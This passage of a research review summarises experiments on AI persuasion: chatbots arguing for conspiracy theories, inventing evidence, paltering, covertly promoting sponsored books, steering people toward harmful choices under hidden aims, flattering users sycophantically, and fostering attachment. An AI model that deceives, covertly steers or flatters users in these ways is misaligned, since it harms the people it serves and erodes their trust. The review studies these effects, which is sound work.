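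*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether truth has any advantage in persuasion. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue that the theory was true or false. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false. The experiments had no control group, so the results are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

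The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o did about as well as this version in both directions, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

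| Model arguing that the theory was true | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Part of the accuracy instruction's effect came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the standard model's effect. It did this partly by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, so fact-checkers who test each statement separately would not detect it. The bank's chatbot would be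 paltering if it left out the penalty.

These results suggest that the content of the claims matters, not just their number. The AI made about 12 or 13 substantive claims per conversation in each of the first three experiments, although that average combines arguments for and against the theories. The accuracy instruction weakened the case for the theories without reducing the number of claims much. Facts probably offer less support for a false conclusion than false claims do.

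In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and told them they could invent evidence. Three complied in most conversations. Of these, Claude had the largest effect even though its share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, so more lying did not mean more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but not every developer had done so.

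The same work found some advantages for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, people drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it. It rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, though this increase could have been due to chance. Everyone in these experiments was unsure at the start, so the results may not apply to committed believers or firm sceptics.

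Telling a model to be truthful is not a complete safeguard either. In a commentary on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). A model with more information about one side of a question may mislead people without being told to.

### Personalised arguments

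Many people expected AI to be persuasive because it could tailor its arguments to each listener. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes this as a recurring worry since Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data from Facebook profiles to target voters. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) reviews research indicating that messages that match a person's traits may seem more relevant to them and lead them to relate the message to themselves. As Salvi and colleagues point out, though, tailoring can only help if different groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers dispute how much they do.

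Experiments conflict on how much personalisation adds to AI persuasion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation. In the 19-model study, personalisation added 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), less than a twentieth of the average effect. None of the three methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point. The methods included giving the model a person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and training models on conversations that came with details such as age, education and party.

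Matz and colleagues matched messages to a psychological profile, whereas the 19-model study mostly personalised using people's opinions, demographics and politics. A profile may also matter more for a written message, which has no other way to adapt. In a conversation, even a chatbot with no data about a person can respond to what they say. If the bank's customer mentions that her boiler is failing, the chatbot can address that worry even if it hasn't seen her file. The 19-model study therefore compared a chatbot that adapted during the conversation with one that also had information about the person beforehand.

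That may reconcile the two results, but other evidence weakens the case for personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. Its result on interaction conflicts with the much larger 19-model study, so its experiments may have been too small to detect modest gains from tailoring or interaction. The GPT-4 debates seemed to show a strong benefit from personal data until the correction removed that claim.

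For short political conversations with strangers, a campaign would probably gain more by telling its chatbot to use facts than by buying data on voters. The 19-model study gave its chatbots a few facts and opinions about each person, far less than an app could learn from months of conversation with the same user.

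## Can AI systems get people to act?

AI systems can get people to do small things. In experiments, short conversations with a chatbot have led people to sign real petitions, give money to charity and choose products that researchers had secretly picked for promotion. But the instructions that make a chatbot best at changing opinions don't make it best at getting people to act, so experiments on opinions are a poor guide to what people will do.

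### From opinions to acts

Most research on AI persuasion has measured opinions. Hölbling and colleagues sorted the outcomes in this literature into attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and warned that some measures are closer than others to a real change in behaviour. The bank's customer might come to agree that the three-year account is a good idea, and even tell the chatbot that she will open one next week, but never fill in the form.

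*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial of 915 American adults who had never completed this screening. Researchers randomly assigned them to read a message written by AI, talk to a chatbot, read materials written by experts, or receive no message. The AI message and the chatbot each raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 points for the experts' materials. For a colonoscopy, a much more demanding procedure, the AI did better than no message but no better than the experts' materials. The researchers did not establish how many people went on to take either test.

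### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people actually signed petitions. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults recruited through Prolific. Most participants discussed one of eight real petitions with an AI, on subjects such as proportional representation, facial recognition and the treatment of sows. About one in five chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead, such as recycling. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the models had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing that aim.

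Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open a separate page, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. They could stop at any stage, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people in the control group. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment used some newer models, different instructions and two new petitions, and any of these could explain the larger effect.

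The researchers also gave people several ways to help the organisation behind the petition.

| What people could do | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Sign the petition (first experiment) | +12.8 points |
| Sign the petition (second experiment) | +19.7 points |
| Leave a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity (first experiment) | +11.3 points |
| Choose the organisation to receive 25p from the researchers (second experiment) | +6.1 points |
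| Give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 (first experiment) | about 8p more |
| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click (first experiment) | 2.3 more clicks |

The clicking task was the most tedious and had the weakest result. An extra 2.3 clicks raised only about 7p per person, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. AI may therefore have less influence when an act takes more effort, although clicks and signatures are hard to compare directly.

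The control group received the same payment and had the same chance to sign, so paid participants' desire to please the researchers can't explain the difference between the groups. People may still have signed to please the chatbot they had just talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that the effects in their own study were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. Those experiments varied widely, so the comparison is rough.

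### Why the most informative chatbots did not win the most signatures

If the chatbots that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures, researchers could use results about opinions to predict action. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of their AI persuaders. The first experiment used five models with three kinds of instructions each, making 15 versions. For each version, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

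These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few versions. A standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. All eight strategies in the second experiment also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which made any correlation harder to detect. The two effects could therefore be moderately related without these experiments showing it.

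The results for factual information are stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, giving facts about the subject was among the best ways to raise support but the worst way to gain signatures.

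People's own reports fit this pattern. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said taught them the most also raised support the most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero. Making many factual claims therefore seems to explain much of how AI changes opinions, but it doesn't seem to explain how AI gets people to sign.

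Facts still raised signing by 16.2 points in the second experiment, which would be a large effect for most campaigns, but the other strategies raised it more.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through increasingly firm commitments | 20.6 |
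| Give facts about the petition's subject | 16.2 |

The remaining four strategies fell between the top and bottom of the table. With only about 1,000 people per strategy, the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over planning could easily be due to chance. The choice of strategy mattered much more for people's support for the petition than for whether they signed it. Effects on support ranged from almost nothing, at 0.02 standard deviations, to 0.25.

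Some of these strategies are closer to manipulation than others. A chatbot that helps someone plan helps her do what she has already decided to do. Getting her to agree to a series of small statements may rely on her wish to appear consistent, and another strategy asked people to imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. Planning worked about as well, so the experiments did not show that a chatbot needs this kind of pressure.

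### Persuading doubters and mobilising supporters

One explanation for the gap is that AI changes opinions in some people and behaviour in others. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, which is getting people who already agree to act. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by how strongly they had supported the petition beforehand. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and behaviour mostly among people who had.

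Strong supporters have little room to move up a seven-point scale, which alone could produce part of this pattern. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the difference. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation from an experiment designed to test it.

Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people about a petition that 60 of them already support. One gives facts, which raises the 40 doubters' support from 3 to 4 on a 7-point scale. That isn't enough to make them sign, but the chatbot gets five supporters to sign. The other chatbot helps people plan, and gets 20 supporters to sign without changing anyone's opinion.

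| Invented example | Average change in support | Signatures gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives facts | 0.4 points out of 7 | 5 |
| Chatbot that helps people plan | 0 | 20 |

A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the second chatbot had no influence. The campaign behind the petition would much prefer it.

A chatbot could change the result of an election or a fundraising drive without changing anyone's mind, since the result depends partly on which supporters take part. Experiments on opinions would miss this effect, because the people easiest to persuade in them are those who disagree at the start.

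### Raising money for Save the Children

In the last of their 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, the British firm that had supplied the canvassers for the policy conversations. To give the firm's canvassers the best chance, the researchers chose Save the Children as the charity, because AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

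Eighteen canvassers took part, with the same pay and prizes as before. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed the model to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation would achieve. This strategy, one of several used in the petition experiments, differs from giving facts about a problem in general. As before, the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI.

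After a text conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The control group talked about a non-political topic and then had the same choice.

| Persuader | People who talked to them | Extra donation per person, compared with control (95% interval) | Extra money per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p) | £213 |
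| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p) | £66 |

The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p per person (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Its effect was more than three times as large as theirs, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. If the canvassers' true effect were at the top of its interval, for example, the AI's would be less than twice as large.

The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9p more on average. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors in every hundred could account for at most 6p of the AI's 14.7p lead per person, and the rest must have come from larger donations.

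It is less clear how the AI did this. People rated it higher than the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and information, with the largest difference, 15.0 points out of 100, on help with forming a plan. But people who have just given money may look back more favourably on the whole conversation, so these ratings can't show which technique worked. Slowing the AI to human speed had removed its lead on opinions, but the donation experiment didn't test whether it would also remove its lead on donations.

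The donation was also unlike the ones canvassers normally ask for. People were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, and the most they could give was £1. AppcoUK's figures work out at about £36.50 per donor, all of it the donor's own money. Canvassers may be better at winning larger gifts, but this experiment could not test that. The researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later and detected no effect from either persuader.

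### Choosing a product

Companies have an interest in chatbots that can influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book after the study. Without telling most of them, the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote, so a person choosing at random would pick a promoted one about 20% of the time.

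Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied how hard the system pushed the promoted books and whether it did so openly. They also asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each person named that were promoted, averaged across people, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

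| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with promoted books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed promoted books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose promoted books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
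| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own. The 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, and the search page did not reliably beat random choice. The large increase came when the chatbot began to persuade, and it was similar for all five models.

Disclosing the promotion with a warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share of people who chose a promoted book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure may still have had an effect on choices, since the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from no reduction to a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labels in a separate experiment a few weeks after the unlabelled version, so some of the change could come from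 who took part.

The models behaved much the same with labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Telling the models to hide their aim had a larger effect. They promoted the books less strongly, and their influence fell by about 20 points. Even so, they steered far more people than the search page did, and few people could tell which books they had favoured.

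To see how the models steered people, the researchers compared how the models described promoted books and other books. In the openly persuasive version without labels, descriptions of promoted books were 67 words longer on average and almost always more enthusiastic. The models included warnings and reservations in their descriptions of the other books, or gave them only a flat sentence. The models rarely made outright false claims, but they often made flattering claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue.

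When the models expressed more reservations about the other books, people were also more likely to choose a promoted one. Because the models decided when to use this technique, the link doesn't prove that the technique caused the choice. But it suggests that a label on the promoted book may address only part of the problem, because the label doesn't cover what the chatbot says about the other books. The bank's chatbot could similarly steer its customer by praising the three-year account and mentioning only the drawbacks of the others.

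The study provides less evidence about whether a chatbot can make people spend money. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues think this suggests the chatbots produced real conviction, since people the chatbots had influenced were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive versions.

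However, the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people preferred a dollar to a book, so they can't have cared much which one they chose. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can strongly influence which option people pick when they are already choosing and have little at stake, but not that it can get them to buy something they would otherwise have done without.

### Advice with a hidden aim

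Nobody in these experiments lost much by following the AI. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could steer people towards options that were bad for them. Their 233 participants considered invented situations involving either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones.

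For someone who wanted a fitness tracker on a budget, for example, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional situations, the good option was to take practical steps to address the problem. The harmful ones were to avoid it, vent without trying to solve it, or blame oneself.

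Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had a secret target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the person chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of established manipulation tactics. The researchers treated each person's highest-rated option as their choice and counted how often people switched to a harmful one, including from one harmful option to another.

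| Assistant | Harmful switches, purchases | Harmful switches, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different purchase figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. That would reduce the gap from about 33 points to 26.5, which is still large. The results are also probably less certain than they appear, because each person made three decisions and the tests comparing these percentages assume that every decision is independent.

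The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But both manipulative versions were also given information about the participant's personality and told to consider the vulnerabilities that came with it. The result shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics when it had orders to steer people and information that could help it do so, but not what an assistant with a milder commercial incentive would do.

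Most people did not seem to realise that the assistant had a hidden aim. In the purchase situations, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who talked to the neutral one. In their written comments, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% when the assistant also had the list of tactics. These comments were less common in the emotional situations, at 8% and 10%. The researchers had not asked directly about hidden motives, so some people may have been suspicious without saying so.

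### The limits of ethical experiments

The petition, donation and book experiments measured real choices, but those choices took little money or effort and did people little harm. Sabour and colleagues offered people harmful options, but participants only imagined being the person in each situation, spent no money and learned afterwards which option was best. The researchers also excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, who might be more vulnerable to a manipulative assistant.

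Researchers can't ethically talk people into emptying a savings account or stopping a medicine to see how many comply, so experiments on harmful acts can rarely measure whether people actually carry them out.

The results for small acts may not carry over to larger ones. A person who stands to lose £10,000 has more reason to check what a chatbot tells her than one who is giving away part of a £1 bonus. She may also have days to change her mind or ask somebody else, whereas people in these experiments usually acted within minutes of the conversation. But a real manipulator can begin with small requests and return to the same person for weeks, which none of these experiments tested.

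Researchers could learn more by testing how often a conversation with an AI leads people to do things that are good for them but take time and effort. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest vaccination and dieting as possible subjects. The cancer screening trial could have been such a test if the researchers had also recorded who returned a stool sample or attended a colonoscopy.

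## How do people come to trust a chatbot?

People's trust in a chatbot depends on how it treats them as well as on how accurate it is. In experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it sounded more conversational and when it took their side, although neither made its answers better. Warmth makes people feel more attached to a chatbot and slightly more inclined to rely on it. The evidence is weaker for two other suspected causes of trust, which are that a chatbot is always available and that it talks about itself.

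Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, propose a theory of why such features matter. They treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, meaning information that reaches a person through what seems to be a social partner. How far the testimony changes her mind depends on how reliable she thinks it is, compared with how sure she already was. In a simple version of this model:

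new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × what the chatbot says

Here w is the weight the bank's customer gives the chatbot, from 0 to 1. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the three-year account suits her, and the chatbot puts it at 80%. She moves to 50% if w is 0.25 and to 70% if w is 0.75, although the argument she hears is the same.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that a company can change w by adjusting features such as memory, persona and agreeableness, which they compare to dials. Researchers have tested some of these features more directly than others.

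| Feature of the chatbot | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Conversational manner | Tested: raised trust in false health information |
| Agreement with the user | Tested: raised trust and willingness to return |
| Warm, relationship-seeking behaviour | Tested: raised attachment and, slightly, reliance |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Tested: little effect over four weeks |
| Talking about itself | Tested only in combination with other behaviour |
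| Constant availability | Hypothesis |

### Conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational manner leads people to trust false information. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and got an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

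People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. People commonly assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement, and the researchers link the result to people applying this assumption less to the conversational version. Sundar also suggests that people see a reply to their exact question as tailored to them.

The researchers then showed some people a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before they could go on, others could click one if they wished, and the rest saw neither an icon nor a button. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. People who choose to check an answer may have doubted it already, so the results for the optional button alone can't show that checking lowered their trust.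 The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry does not report its results separately.

Because every answer contained false information, the experiment also can't show whether the conversational chatbot made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The chatbot may have raised their trust in true and false answers equally, which would still be harmful when a false answer is about cancer.

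Longer answers may have a similar effect. Morrin and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer answers made people more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. The AI persuaders that beat the elite debaters may therefore have gained some trust from the length of their replies.

People's expectations of a chatbot also affect how much they trust it. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which everyone talked to the same chatbot after hearing different accounts of its motives. People told it was benevolent found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than did those told it was neutral or manipulative. But only 24% of those told it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service came to see it as malicious. A company's description of its chatbot can therefore raise trust before the conversation starts, while a warning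 about its motives may convince only a minority.

### Agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins asked whether that was all right. The top commenter on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

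Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such answers affect people. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified and morally acceptable or the opposite.

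Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how the ratings differed between people who got the agreeing chatbot and those who got the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
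| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people had settled views about their own quarrels. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one.

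People also trusted the agreeing chatbot more. In the live chat, they rated both its competence and its integrity more than 0.4 points higher on scales from 0 to 7, and they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These differences are modest and come from a single conversation, but even a small preference for agreement matters when developers train models on users' ratings.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear whether agreement raised people's trust or a chatbot that called their behaviour unacceptable lowered it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it would be difficult to write ones they would see as neutral.

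In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed human more, by about 0.6 points for competence and 1.1 for integrity. Yet an agreeing reply changed their view of the dispute by about as much whether it was labeled as human or AI. This is some evidence against the theory that trust determines how much weight people give to testimony, since people who trusted the AI less should have changed their view less.

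One finding does fit the theory. Agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But the researchers measured this impression rather than assigning it, so people who liked the verdict may have been more willing to call the adviser objective. In their comments, people often described even the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Someone who believes she has had an impartial second opinion has little reason to look for another. The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

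Warm wording made no difference to how people judged the dispute, and very little to their trust. Liao and Sundar's conversational chatbot did gain trust, but it answered factual questions, where people may rely more on manner because they can't judge the content. Warmth also has little time to take effect in a single reply.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth over four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Their definition of relationship-seeking included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

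Researchers usually change a chatbot's personality by giving it written instructions, but users can undo these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead, which changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. The researchers gathered about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then searched for a single list of numbers, the vector v, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations at one middle layer, and less likely when they subtracted it. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

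steered activations = original activations + λ × v

Suppose the activations were three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector was (0.4, 0.2, −0.2). A dose of 0.5 would add half the vector, giving (2.2, −0.9, 0.4), and a dose of −1 would subtract the whole vector, giving (1.6, −1.2, 0.7). The later layers use the changed numbers, so the dose affects every reply. When simulated users demanded a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

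The researchers applied the vector to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at 1 it sought a relationship most strongly. In a test with 297 people, participants noticed the change and the chatbot stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. About a third of the people in the main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

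The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on 100-point scales.

| What people reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
| Finding it likeable | +5.4 |
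| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The measure of reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice. Reliance rose with the relationship-seeking versions even though people found them no more helpful, so usefulness doesn't seem to explain the rise. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. The topic mattered more. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People may therefore come to rely on an ordinary chatbot more because of what they discuss with it than because of how warmly it answers.

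These results can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement. When Kirk and colleagues ran standard tests on the steered model, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The doses in the trial covered a narrower range, but the warmer versions were probably also more agreeable, and people may have felt understood partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

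### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have more). The two usually go together, but a person may reach for her phone more and more often while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this separation between liking and wanting among people who used relationship-seeking chatbots.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. People also felt less understood over time. Their ratings fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for those that sought a relationship more strongly.

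People came to want the chatbot more over the month. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may be ordinary sadness about something ending. After the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were also 5.8 points more interested in having AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

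Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% chose to. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session in a separate trial. Participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so this comparison is weaker than those within each trial. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a relationship-avoiding one.

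When the researchers grouped people by how their ratings had changed over a month, 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about four percentage points. The estimated difference was larger, at one more person for every 11, between people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics and people who had neither. The pattern describes trends in a few ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

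The attachment did not measurably improve wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warmer version, but this improvement shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

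Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of around 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may like a chatbot that asks about their day but find it false when it claims to have had a childhood. The trial established the shape of the curve but did not test this explanation.

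Commercial chatbots may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased over that period. The median model from 2025 behaved like their steered model at a dose of about 0.3. A company that tests its chatbot in single conversations would also see warmth at its most appealing, before people have had time to tire of it.

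### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A four-week trial with ChatGPT produced more mixed results on human-like design. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

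The engaging voice was the most human-like version of the chatbot but had the weakest effect on dependence, so a more human-like chatbot does not always make people more dependent. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale with the engaging voice than with text. This measure covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

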